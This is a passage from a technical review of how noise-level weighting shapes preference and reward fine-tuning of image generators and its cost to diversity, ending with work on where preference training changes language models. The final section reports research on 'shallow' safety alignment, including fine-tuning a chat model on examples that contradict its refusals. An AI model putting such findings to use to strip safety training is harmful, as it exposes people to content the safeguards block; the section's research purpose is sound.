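For a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻, Kang and colleagues write the Diffusion-DPO loss at noise level s in a form equivalent to

L = −log σ( β · T · λ(s) · [r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)] )

r(x) = ‖ε − ε_q(z)‖² − ‖ε − ε_p(z)‖²

Here ε_p(z) and ε_q(z) are the noise estimates of the trained and reference networks, r is the reward, and T is the number of noise levels. λ(s) is the timestep weight, which Kang and colleagues say earlier work treated as a constant.

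A constant λ weights errors in the predicted noise equally at every noise level (the bottom row of the table above). The same λ gives errors in the predicted velocity more weight at low noise levels. The sizes of the errors also vary with the noise level, so the table alone doesn't show which levels dominate.

Kang and colleagues therefore measured r directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 900,000 pairs of pictures ranked by people. They divided the noise levels into ten ranges and averaged the size of r over 500 pairs in each. The average was smallest at high noise, so the preference signal is weakest where the model determines the layout.

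They tried two corrections. One samples high noise levels more often, and the other makes λ(s) grow with the noise, as 1 + c · norm(1/√SNR), where norm rescales the values across noise levels and c is 1 or 2. They combined these with a third change, a reference model that follows the trained model within a set distance. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model's picture scored higher than the base model's, averaged over five automated scorers.

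| Version of Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% |
| More draws at high noise | 67.8% |
| Moving reference | 76.8% |
| Moving reference, more draws at high noise | 77.0% |
| Moving reference, more draws and larger λ at high noise | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the moving reference. Sampling high noise levels more often made the standard method slightly worse, and the larger λ added about two points. Each figure is based on 2,500 images, so chance could explain part of these small differences. Kang and colleagues did not test the larger λ with a fixed reference.

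Their measurements of drift are more useful for predicting damage. Drawing high noise more often made the model diverge sharply from the pretrained one at high noise. Adding the larger λ reduced this divergence, even though the win rate rose. Because λ multiplies β, it also strengthens the pull towards the reference. Two corrections that both emphasise high noise can therefore have opposite effects on how far the model moves from the pretrained one at those noise levels.

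Like Kang and colleagues, *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) favours moving influence away from low noise. The two papers can seem to disagree because they count timesteps in opposite directions. Kang and colleagues count from the start of generation, where the picture is pure noise. *SIPO* counts from the clean picture, so the "early" timesteps it blames for making Diffusion-DPO unstable, 0 to 63 of 1,000, have the lowest noise levels. It recommends training on the later ones.

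Yang and colleagues found these steps by comparing the probability the model gives a denoising step with the probability that step has when the clean image is known. The ratio of the two fell below 0.9 only at the lowest noise levels. A denoising step there allows very little randomness, so even a small error in the model's estimate makes the correct step look improbable.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the 60 lowest noise levels improved how well the reward r separated preferred from rejected pictures. But r still fell for both, which means the model was getting worse at denoising even the preferred pictures, and that low noise was not the only cause of the damage.

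The loss was larger in video. Yang and colleagues trained the generator CogVideoX-2B with Diffusion-DPO and tested it on VBench, a benchmark of video quality and of how well videos match their prompts. The score rose from 80.9 to 81.2 after 500 steps, then fell to 67.3 after 1,000. A version that masked unreliable low-noise steps and limited the weights of the rest prevented this forgetting, scoring 81.5 after 1,000 steps. But it also rescaled individual training examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by noise level.

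The visible changes fit the idea that low noise governs detail. Kang and colleagues found that standard Diffusion-DPO altered pictures only subtly. In Yang and colleagues' examples from long training runs, colours deteriorated and halos often appeared around objects. However, nobody counted these faults by noise level.

### Reinforcement learning step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no fixed pairs. The model generates a group of pictures for one prompt, and a reward model scores them. Each picture's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Flow-GRPO, the version for flow models, adds random noise at each generation step so that each step has a probability. It gives every step of a picture the same advantage, and training makes the steps that produced above-average pictures more likely.

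He and colleagues show that it isn't. They find that the gradient from a step at noise share s, expressed through the velocity, has a factor of

√(Δs · (1 − s)/s)

where Δs is the length of the step. With steps of equal length, this factor is 3 at 10% noise for every 1/3 at 90%, so low noise has nine times the influence. The sampler adds little randomness at low noise, and a small shift in the predicted step then changes its probability a great deal.

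The noise-aware weight multiplies the loss at each denoising step by the size of the noise added there, which is proportional to √(Δs · s/(1 − s)). This weight and the loss's existing factor multiply to Δs, so steps of equal length have equal influence. The weight was tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. After 1,200 training steps, the weight raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92. Together with two other changes, it brought the score to 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO.

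The KL penalty has a timestep weighting of its own. When one inserts the noise schedule of He and colleagues into their formula for the penalty at a single step, it becomes proportional to

Δs · ((1 − s)/s) · ‖v_p − v_q‖²

where v_p and v_q are the velocities predicted by the trained model and the reference model. The same change in velocity costs 81 times as much at 10% noise as at 90%. The penalty therefore protects detail much more strongly than layout.

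Low noise levels dominate the first updates, but the velocity can eventually move further from the reference at high noise levels. If each step could change independently until the reward term balanced the penalty, the standard weights would leave the velocity 9 times as far from the reference at 90% noise as at 10%. The noise-aware weight would increase this ratio to 81 because it applies only to the reward term. Real training stops earlier and all the steps share parameters, so these figures give only the direction of the effect.

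This also makes total KL hard to interpret. When He and colleagues trained another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, their full method needed 80 steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached in 300, and its KL was lower. Since the penalty gives little weight to changes at high noise, moving the learning there can reduce the total KL even if the layout changes more. Even if KL predicts forgetting in image models, a low total may be weak evidence that the model has kept its range of compositions.

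Savani and colleagues also shift influence to high-noise steps. They credit each step with its own change in the estimated score and standardise these changes across all steps together, so the larger changes at high noise count for more. Standardising each step separately removed this extra weight and slowed learning.

Their GenEval results suggest that the extra influence may have improved layout. With the usual guidance towards the prompt, counting improved from 0.64 under Flow-GRPO to 0.70 and position from 0.24 to 0.29, while scores for colours and for matching attributes to objects stayed the same. Counting and position depend on layout, so this pattern fits the frequency argument. But the differences are small, and without guidance the two methods had the same overall score.

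### Which noise levels a reward needs

These methods all assume that high noise levels should have more influence than they get by default. Ma and colleagues tested how far this assumption depends on the reward. They used a small flow model that takes no prompts and was pretrained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cars and frogs.

In each round, the model generated 64 pictures in groups of 16, and a reward function scored them. The model was then trained on these pictures with fresh noise added, to denoise the above-average ones better and the below-average ones worse. As in Diffusion-DPO, a drop in denoising loss served as a proxy for a rise in the picture's probability. Runs lasted up to 800 updates and used no KL penalty. The main comparisons had three runs per setting.

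The weight on the velocity error was proportional to s^(2(1 − α)). At α = 1 all noise levels get equal weight, and at α = 0 the weights match the clean-picture loss. Lower values put more weight on high noise. At α = −1, an error at 90% noise gets 6,561 times the weight of the same error at 10%. Ma and colleagues matched the overall size of the loss across weightings at the start of training, so that none would win merely by taking bigger steps. The table gives the best of seven α values between −1 and 2, judged by each run's highest validation reward.

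| Reward | What scores well | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-A35 | A car, with red in a set region | −1 |
| Mixed | A car, with fine red texture in that region | −1 |
| CLIP | A car, according to a network that matches pictures with text | −1 |
| SimCLR | A car, according to a network trained without labels | −1 |
| Edge | Edges with the same statistics as in real photographs | 0 |
| Digit7 | A handwritten seven | −0.5 |

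All six rewards did best with more weight on high noise than the velocity loss gives. The best α was the same at all five loss sizes tested for every reward except Mixed and Digit7. The lowest α in this comparison was −1, and a wider search found −3 best for both CLIP and Mixed.

The choice of weighting had a large effect on the peak reward. With the CLIP reward, which runs from 0 to 1, the average peak was 0.39 at α = 0 and 0.86 at α = −3. With Digit7, it was 0.65 at α = 0 and 0.31 with equal weights.

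The rule that layout rewards need high noise and texture rewards need low noise fits Edge, which needed the least emphasis on high noise, but not Mixed, which rewards fine red texture and still did best at high noise. Mixed multiplies the texture score by the probability that the picture shows a car, so texture adds almost nothing to the reward until the model draws cars.

Results varied more in larger text-to-image models, though each setting was run only once. A reward for legible text worked best with α between 0.5 and 1, and GenEval worked best with the clean-picture weights. With PickScore, equal weights scored highest after 200 updates, but α = −0.5 and α = −1 scored higher than equal weights by update 300.

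### Corrections at different noise levels

The theory explains why Mixed behaves as it does. Ma and colleagues derive how the velocity must change at each noise level to turn the reference distribution q into p\*, the optimum under a KL penalty. In terms of clean pictures, the correction is

(E\*[x | z] − E_q[x | z]) / s

Each E is the average of the clean pictures that could have produced z, weighted by p\* or by q.

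Suppose a tenth of the model's pictures show cars and the reward favours cars. At 95% noise, z could have come from almost any picture, so the average under p\* gives cars much more weight than the model's own average does, and the correction is large. If z plainly shows a frog at 5% noise, both averages show that frog and the correction is close to zero. At low noise, a reward can change the outcome only if it scores nearly identical pictures differently, such as two versions of one car with different texture.

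Under Ma and colleagues' behavioural-gap hypothesis, the best weighting depends on the gap between the model's current behaviour and the behaviour the reward favours. The best weighting should therefore change as training closes that gap.

To look for signs of this, they divided the noise levels into twelve ranges and measured the cosine between the gradients from each pair of ranges, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is the inner product from the interference formula divided by the sizes of the two gradients. Gradients from the same batch of pictures often pointed in similar directions across noise levels, but much of this similarity disappeared when they came from separate batches. In 75 of 80 checkpoints, the part of the gradient that varied between batches was larger than the part that stayed the same.

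In successful runs with the car rewards, gradients agreed reliably in only a few noise ranges. Digit7's target lies outside the pretraining data, and a larger part of its gradients was stable. In one Digit7 run, agreement faded as the reward rose. With the CLIP reward, agreement gradually shifted towards middle and low noise levels.

Agreement between gradients at different noise levels doesn't reliably predict whether the reward will improve, though. In two runs, with Auto-A35 and SimCLR, the gradients aligned more closely and grew larger while the reward deteriorated. With CLIP, one run deteriorated as agreement fell. These cosines also compare noise levels only within the new task, so they can't be used to tell whether an update harms an older ability.

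The shift towards low noise led Ma and colleagues to schedule the weights. They strongly emphasised high noise at first, then moved towards more even weights between updates 160 and 260 for CLIP and Mixed, and between updates 200 and 400 for Digit7.

| Reward | Best fixed α | Peak reward | Schedule for α | Peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −3 | 0.865 | −3 to 0 | 0.911 |
| Mixed | −3 | 0.908 | −3 to −0.5 | 0.987 |
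| Digit7 | 0 | 0.654 | −2 to 1 | 0.690 |

Digit7 gives the clearest evidence that order matters. Equal weights did poorly when used from the start of training but were useful after a phase at high noise. Another Digit7 schedule, from −2 to 0, did slightly worse than the best fixed weighting, so a schedule's direction alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Ma and colleagues also chose the schedules after seeing earlier learning curves, which makes the gains less surprising.

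For simulated robots learning from scratch, they reversed the schedule so that it moved towards high noise. The reversed schedule beat the best fixed weighting on average for two tasks, but the fixed weighting did better in a later batch of runs on one of them. They did not measure the behavioural gap itself, so the hypothesis remains an interpretation of these results.

All these comparisons measure reward gained but not abilities lost. A CLIP reward of 0.91 means the scorer gives the average picture a 91% probability of being a car. The generator used to draw ten kinds of object, so succeeding at this task mostly means no longer drawing the other nine. Ma and colleagues did not measure how varied the cars were, or how easily the model could return to drawing frogs. Peak scores also leave out what happens later in a run, so the CLIP runs with fixed weights keep their best score even though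 they ended in collapse.

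## Does training at high noise or at low noise cost more image diversity?

Training an image generator on a reward tends to make its pictures more alike. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, give the example of the prompt "a bear washing dishes". Cartoons usually score higher than photographs for this prompt, because most such scenes in the pretraining data are cartoons, and after enough training the model draws only cartoons. To counter this, they start the training at low noise. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, argue that training only at low noise harms diversity and that high noise should be included from the start.

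Neither group doubts that the high-noise steps determine most of the variety among images. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by generating images that shared their first denoising steps and then diverged, and scoring their similarity with DreamSim, a network trained to judge likeness as people do. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. This could justify sparing those steps in training to preserve variety, or training on them because a small change there may be enough to raise the reward.

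### Starting at low noise

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 denoising steps. Their main reward was CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the prompt. They compared their method, B²-DiffuRL, with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which gives every step the same credit for the final score.

B²-DiffuRL differs from DDPO in two ways. It starts by training on only the 14 lowest-noise steps and gradually expands to all 20. It also makes three finished pictures from the same half-formed one and trains by comparing the best with the worst. If the half-formed picture is already a cartoon, all three will be cartoons, so the comparison can't favour cartoons over photographs.

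The table shows the Inception Score after 25,600 scored pictures. This variant uses CLIP embeddings instead of class labels, which keeps the values near 1.3.

| Prompts | Base model | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals doing things | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
| Coloured fruit and vegetables | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Objects in given positions | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

B²-DiffuRL also had a higher CLIPScore than DDPO almost throughout training, so it didn't keep its variety by learning less. It preserved nearly all the variety for animals, but for the other two kinds of prompt it lost about two thirds and three quarters as much as DDPO did. It also helped with an online form of DPO, which learns from pairs of the model's own pictures, raising the score for animals from 1.290 to 1.305.

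But these results provide little evidence about noise levels. When Hu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, starting at low noise improved the reward, and it was the branching that helped preserve diversity.

The 14 steps they train first also include fairly high noise. In another test, they made 256 groups of three pictures, each group from a shared intermediate picture. With two steps left, only 8% of the groups contained both a good and a bad match to the prompt. With 14 steps left, 43% did, so much of the content was still undecided. By the end, training covers all 20 steps and the three pictures share only their starting noise, so cartoons can again be compared with photographs.

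### An earlier attempt to spare high noise

The idea of limiting training at high noise goes back at least to *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024). The paper attributes the loss of diversity to too much optimisation at high noise, where a face model determines the structure of the face and the type of hair.

In a test of which noise levels DDPO had changed the model at, the fine-tuned model began each picture and the base model took over partway through. Even when the base model took over halfway, the picture came out much as it would have without the switch. DDPO's visible effects therefore came mostly from the early, high-noise steps. The test covered only 15 pictures per task and measured changes in individual pictures, not the variety among them.

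The proposed remedy, hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), takes a finished picture, adds noise up to a chosen level and trains only on the remaining steps. The fixed version skips at least the three noisiest of 40 steps, and skips the eight noisiest in two of the three arrangements tested. A dynamic version, HRF-D, picks the starting level where the reward improves most without the picture moving far from the original.

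They tested both on a model that generates faces without prompts. One reward was an aesthetic score, another favoured large compressed files, and the third favoured small ones. None measured how well a picture matched a text. The Vendi Scores below are computed from CLIP embeddings of 2,142 pictures.

| Reward | Result | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | Aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
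| | Vendi Score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Large files | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| | Vendi Score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |
| Small files | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| | Vendi Score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |

For aesthetic quality, HRF kept almost all the variety but achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward, and a model that has barely learned the task should still be varied. The HRF-D result is more persuasive because it achieved 68% of the gain and lost much less variety than DDPO. However, a DDPO model stopped at the same reward might also have kept more variety.

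This problem doesn't affect the large-file results, because HRF and HRF-D beat DDPO on both reward and variety. However, HRF-D's pictures looked very different from the originals, and pictures full of irregular detail may count as varied simply because they are hard to compress. Rewarding small files raised the Vendi Score above the base model's for every method, so reward training doesn't always reduce measured variety.

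### Five steps or twenty

In *iADD* (October 2026), Neupane and colleagues used the set-up of Hu and colleagues, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 20 denoising steps and CLIPScore as the reward. They first compared ordinary DDPO with a version that trains on any five of the 20 steps. At comparable reward, the five-step version had the higher Inception Score. They then added branching and compared training on any five steps with training on low-noise steps only. The low-noise version had the lower Inception Score, but they don't mention matching reward in this comparison.

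The low-noise version is more extreme than B²-DiffuRL, which eventually trains all 20 steps. The full version of iADD also grows to 20 steps, in stages of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The two published methods differ in which steps they train first, but both eventually cover every noise level.

The second comparison also changes two things at once. Five steps drawn at random from 20 include at least one of the five noisiest 81% of the time, but they are also more spread out than the low-noise steps, which are adjacent. The image is nearly the same at adjacent steps, so training on them may push the model repeatedly in one direction. The advantage could come from including high noise or from spreading out the steps. A version trained only on high-noise steps would have helped to separate these explanations, but there wasn't one.

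### What the propositions prove

Neupane and colleagues support their choice of steps with two propositions. The first concerns how far training moves a finished picture. If S is the set of trained steps, the movement is approximately

δx = Σ J(t) · b(t) · δε(t), summed over t in S

Here δε(t) is the change in the network's noise estimate at step t, b(t) converts that change into a shift in the noisy picture, and J(t) describes how much of that shift is left after the remaining steps. Both b(t) and J(t) get smaller as the noise level falls. So for equal changes in the noise estimate, five steps spread over all noise levels move the picture further than the five steps at the lowest noise. Measurements during training confirmed the larger movement.

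Moving further could just as well mean more damage, because under the KL law of forgetting, a model that has drifted further should have lost more. The effect on diversity also depends on the direction of the movement, not only its size. Suppose two pictures sit at −1 and +1 on a scale from photograph to cartoon. If both move up by 1, they end at 0 and 2 and are as different as before. If they instead move towards each other by 1, they both end at 0 and the variety is gone.

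Neupane and colleagues bridge this gap by suggesting that it is much harder for a model trained only at low noise to reach the same reward, and that its images become simpler as a result. This is plausible, since low-noise steps can do little to change an image's composition, such as whether the whale is on the bike. But their claim is about how much diversity is lost per unit of reward gained, and the proposition doesn't involve reward.

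The second proposition concerns volume. Denoising maps each starting noise to a picture, and the determinant of the map's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) tells how much a small region of starting noise shrinks on the way. On a logarithmic scale the shrinkage adds up over steps:

log |det J| = Σ over trained steps + Σ over untrained steps

Training steers pictures towards high scores, so the proof assumes that each trained step shrinks the region more than the same step did in the base model. With fewer trained steps, the total shrinkage is smaller.

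The conclusion depends on each trained step shrinking the region by about the same amount, however many steps are trained. If training five steps has to raise the reward as much as training 20 would, each step might shrink the region four times as much on the log scale, and the advantage of training fewer would vanish. The proof also assumes that untrained steps stay frozen, but in the experiments all the steps share one small set of added parameters (LoRA), so training at five noise levels also changes the model's behaviour at the other 15. The proposition also favours training fewer steps regardless of which they are, so it supports training only low-noise steps as much as training only high-noise ones.

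Neupane and colleagues also measured the volume directly. The average log-determinant was −25,963 after training on few steps and −27,568 after training on all of them. The difference of 1,605 is 3.7 times its standard error over 24 pairs of prompt and random seed, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Stable Diffusion represents a picture internally as 16,384 numbers at its usual resolution, so the difference amounts to about 10% more width in each direction after training on few steps.

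The two models had used the same amount of computation, but they were not compared at equal reward, so the sparse version may have lost less local volume because it had learned less. Without a figure for the base model, it is also unclear how much of the shrinkage comes from fine-tuning. Local volume is an odd measure of diversity, because a model that drew only cartoons could still turn small differences in starting noise into many different brushstrokes.

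### iADD against DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO

The full method also follows four candidate pictures per prompt, estimates their rewards partway through denoising, drops the unpromising ones and duplicates the promising ones. Neupane and colleagues compared it with DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO, two versions of GRPO for image generators, on 45 prompts that combined animals and activities. In BranchGRPO, pictures share their early steps and then split.

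| Method | CLIPScore | Inception Score | LPIPS within a prompt | Success on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 | 78% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 | 62% |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 | 57% |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 | 88% |

At similar CLIPScores, iADD has the highest diversity of the first three on both measures. Combined with GRPO, it reaches a much higher reward, and its variety within prompts also rises. But these comparisons test the whole method, including the selection of candidates, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of noise levels. The selection also takes a lot of compute. iADD needed 7.4 GPU hours to reach a CLIPScore of 0.388, while DDPO needed 2.6.

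The Inception Score is a coarse measure of diversity. It pools 1,080 pictures from all 45 prompts, so a model that repeated the same picture for each prompt could still score well, because pictures of different subjects, such as a whale on a bike and a cat playing chess, already differ. This variant of the score also treats the entries of a CLIP embedding as class scores, although they aren't. LPIPS compares 24 pictures of the same prompt, so it measures diversity collapse more directly. On LPIPS, iADD's lead over DanceGRPO is less than 1%, and BranchGRPO falls behind DanceGRPO despite its higher Inception Score.

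Success on rare prompts measures reward. Rare prompts are the quarter of prompts on which the base model scored lowest, and an image succeeds if its CLIPScore is above 0.34, the base model's 75th percentile. iADD's high success rate suggests that it learned hard prompts that the other methods neglected. However, Neupane and colleagues acknowledge that a high CLIPScore can be misleading. For "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to an image of cooked chicken beside a chessboard.

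Together, these experiments give fair evidence that training on five spread-out steps reduces diversity less than training on all 20. They don't establish that training at high noise itself preserves diversity.

### Keeping variety without avoiding high noise

Liu, Huang and colleagues train at every noise level but replace the usual KL penalty, which is weakest at high noise. Their constraint holds the model close to the reference model at high noise and is absent at low noise. They also group the pictures for each prompt by similarity and give extra reward to those in small groups, such as a lone photograph among cartoons. Together, the two changes raised diversity by 13% to 18% at equal quality.

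*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of diversity to the training objective itself. When the KL penalty's weight, β, is small, the optimum magnifies small differences in reward. If photographs and cartoons are equally common at first and cartoons score 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.01 the optimal share of cartoons is 99.995%. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring picture. This optimum doesn't depend on which noise levels carry the change, so weighting noise levels can only affect how training approaches the collapse.

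Their remedy, DRIFT, therefore changes the sampling, the prompts and the reward. For each prompt, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones, leaving out those with extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly at high-noise steps, so that one prompt produces a wider range of layouts. It also adds a reward bonus for pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore.

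| Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi Score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 41.4 | 0.27 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.30 |

DRIFT has by far the highest reward and keeps more variety than the other trained models. Measured by DreamSim, it avoids about half of the loss of variety that GRPO causes. But DRIFT's training bonus also uses DreamSim, and DRIFT avoids only 19% of the loss on the Vendi Score and 12% on recall.

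In separate tests of its parts, training on similar pictures beat training on pictures with widely differing rewards. Ordinary sampling would have been a fairer comparison, since the second strategy was deliberately chosen as the opposite of the first. B²-DiffuRL, by contrast, does well with pairs of a best and a worst picture, perhaps because the pictures in each pair share their coarse features. Adding noise to prompts during training raised diversity by 3% to 15%, depending on the measure, but adding it only when generating pictures from the finished model made no noticeable difference.

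### Can a different starting noise bring variety back?

That last result is only weak evidence that the model has lost the missing variety, because random changes to a prompt are a weak test. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one in *It's Never Too Late*. They kept a model frozen, generated four pictures from a prompt and adjusted only the starting noise to make the pictures differ, using a second score to maintain quality.

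For SDXL-Turbo, the Vendi Score rose from 2.0 to 4.0, the maximum for four pictures. The Vendi Score closely resembles the score being optimised, but DreamSim diversity, which was not optimised, also rose from 0.26 to 0.46. Quality improved slightly. For Flux.1 [schnell], a larger model, DreamSim diversity rose from 0.31 to 0.45 with a small loss of quality.

Since the parameters never changed, the models must already have been able to produce these varied pictures, though ordinary sampling rarely did. In the terms used for forgetting, that variety was suppressed rather than erased.

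Optimisation changed the noise mostly in its lowest frequencies, the broad patterns that high-noise steps turn into layout. Strengthening those frequencies in random noise, without optimisation, raised DreamSim diversity to 0.30 for SDXL-Turbo and 0.36 for Flux. The recovered variety therefore seems to be largely in the coarse features that the high-noise steps determine.

These results apply to preference fine-tuning only by analogy, because Harrington and colleagues used models distilled to generate in a few steps and did not fine-tune any of them on preferences. A fair test would run the same search on a base model and its preference-tuned version. If the search recovered as much variety from both, training would have changed only which pictures are likely. If it recovered much less from the tuned model, some of the variety would probably be gone, or at least much harder to find.

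### A comparison that would settle the dispute

The experiments so far vary the noise levels together with the number of steps, the sampling method or the reward achieved. A decisive one would train the same base model on the same reward, always on five of 20 steps, and change only which five:

- the five noisiest steps
- every other step in the noisier half
- five steps spread over the whole range
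- every other step in the less noisy half
- the five least noisy steps

The second and fourth versions separate the effect of high noise from the effect of spreading the steps out. Researchers would compare the models first at equal reward on new prompts, then with drift from the base model matched as well, by adjusting the KL penalty and the learning rate. They would need to measure drift on the finished pictures as well as along the denoising path, since the usual KL gives little weight to changes at high noise. They would also need to measure diversity within each prompt, ideally along with a simple count of photographs and cartoons.

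If the low-noise models lost more diversity at equal reward but not at equal drift, Neupane and colleagues would be right in practice, but only because training at low noise needs more drift to reach the same reward. A difference that remained at equal drift would mean that noise level itself affects diversity, contrary to the KL law. The low-noise models might also never reach the reward of the others, as HRF's modest aesthetic score suggests. In that case, avoiding training at high noise would preserve diversity mainly by limiting what the model can learn.

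## Where in a response does preference training change a language model?

Researchers usually find that preference training changes a language model's predictions most in the opening words of a response. They run the models from before and after training over the same text and compute the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The ordinary token loss gives every position in an answer the same weight, and so does DPO within each answer. If influence followed these weights, training would change the model about as much at the end of an answer as at the start.

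### The opening of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions, which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They collected 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by another model, and had both versions predict every token of these answers. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

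A few tokens can be enough because base models are already able to continue a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with such phrases and let the models write the rest. The table shows how often the resulting answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
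|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it, and the base models had learned this in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of the effect by making the opening likely. (Qi and colleagues also use the pattern to protect refusals, with a penalty that holds the first few tokens in place during later fine-tuning.)

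The chat models had gone through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't attribute the pattern to either. The choice of text also matters, because a chat model almost never writes a harmful answer, so reinforcement learning on its own answers rarely reaches the middle of one. Human-written examples for SFT don't contain refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer either. Qi and colleagues suggest that this explains the shallowness. If so, training would give the later positions of harmful answers hardly any weight, as it does vocabulary that never occurs in the fine-tuning data.

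Even when the change per token declines steeply, most of the total change can occur later in the answer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. If the first five tokens had a divergence of 1.8 each and the next 95 had 0.5 each, the later tokens would contribute 47.5 of the total of 56.5, or 84%. A declining curve alone therefore doesn't establish Qi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the KL divergence from safety training is in the first few tokens.

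### Preference data in general

A separate group, whose first author is also called Qi, studied preference training by itself. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO to the SFT model it started from, using 1,000 ordinary instructions and text that the DPO model generated. The KL divergence was again high at the start and fell as the answer went on. Since the DPO model wrote this text itself, the pattern can't be explained by such text rarely coming up in training.

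In another experiment, the DPO model wrote the first part of each answer and the SFT model wrote the rest. For the same total KL divergence, a reward model scored these answers higher than answers produced by blending the two models at every token. So changes to the early part of an answer seem to raise the reward more per unit of KL than changes to the later part.

Their main experiment cut both answers in every preference pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained on what was left. This amounts to giving each token a weight of 1 before the cut and 0 after it. The second column below shows how often an automated judge preferred the DPO model's answers to a standard model's, adjusted for length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model before DPO, scored 21.5%. The other columns show how often separate reward models, each trained on a different dataset, picked the better of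 two answers.

| Share of each answer kept | DPO win rate | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | Reward model, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.9% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 24.9% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| 33% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% |

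Dropping the second half of every answer did not reduce DPO's gain, but keeping only the first quarter eliminated it. "Shallow" therefore means something much weaker here than it does for refusals, since half of a 400-token answer is 200 tokens. Even so, the openings are informative. In another test on UltraFeedback, reward models that saw only the first tenth of each answer picked the better one 70.5% of the time, compared with 88% for full answers and 50% for guessing. People wrote the answers in the SHP column, so the pattern isn't just a quirk of model-generated text.

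Accuracy changed much more in some categories than it did overall. When trained on half of each answer, the RLHFlow reward model improved from 59.8% to 83.7% accuracy on reasoning, which accounts for most of its overall improvement. The Skywork reward model also got better at reasoning, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%. *Shallow Preference Signals* attributes the improvements to less noise in the shortened data. That is possible, but a gain of 24 points may also mean that something went wrong in training on the full answers.

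Win rates measure what DPO taught the models, not what they forgot, so at an equal win rate, the model trained with zero weight on the second half of each response could have forgotten more or less than the one trained on full responses.

### Equal weights, unequal updates

Gradient size explains part of the concentration. Even when all tokens are weighted equally, the gradient's component for the target token (the actual next one) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The components for all the other tokens also add up to 1 − p, so the whole gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The target component is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, a 50-fold difference. This implicit weighting gives the opening of a refusal more influence when a base model is learning to refuse. The model initially assigns "I cannot" a low probability as a reply to a request,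 so those tokens have a large gradient. After "I cannot fulfill your", the word "request" is easy to predict and has a small one.

Qi and colleagues measured the same imbalance in a safety-trained model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples that contradicted its refusals and recorded the loss and gradient size at each token position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens, and after a few updates the model's predictions had changed most there.

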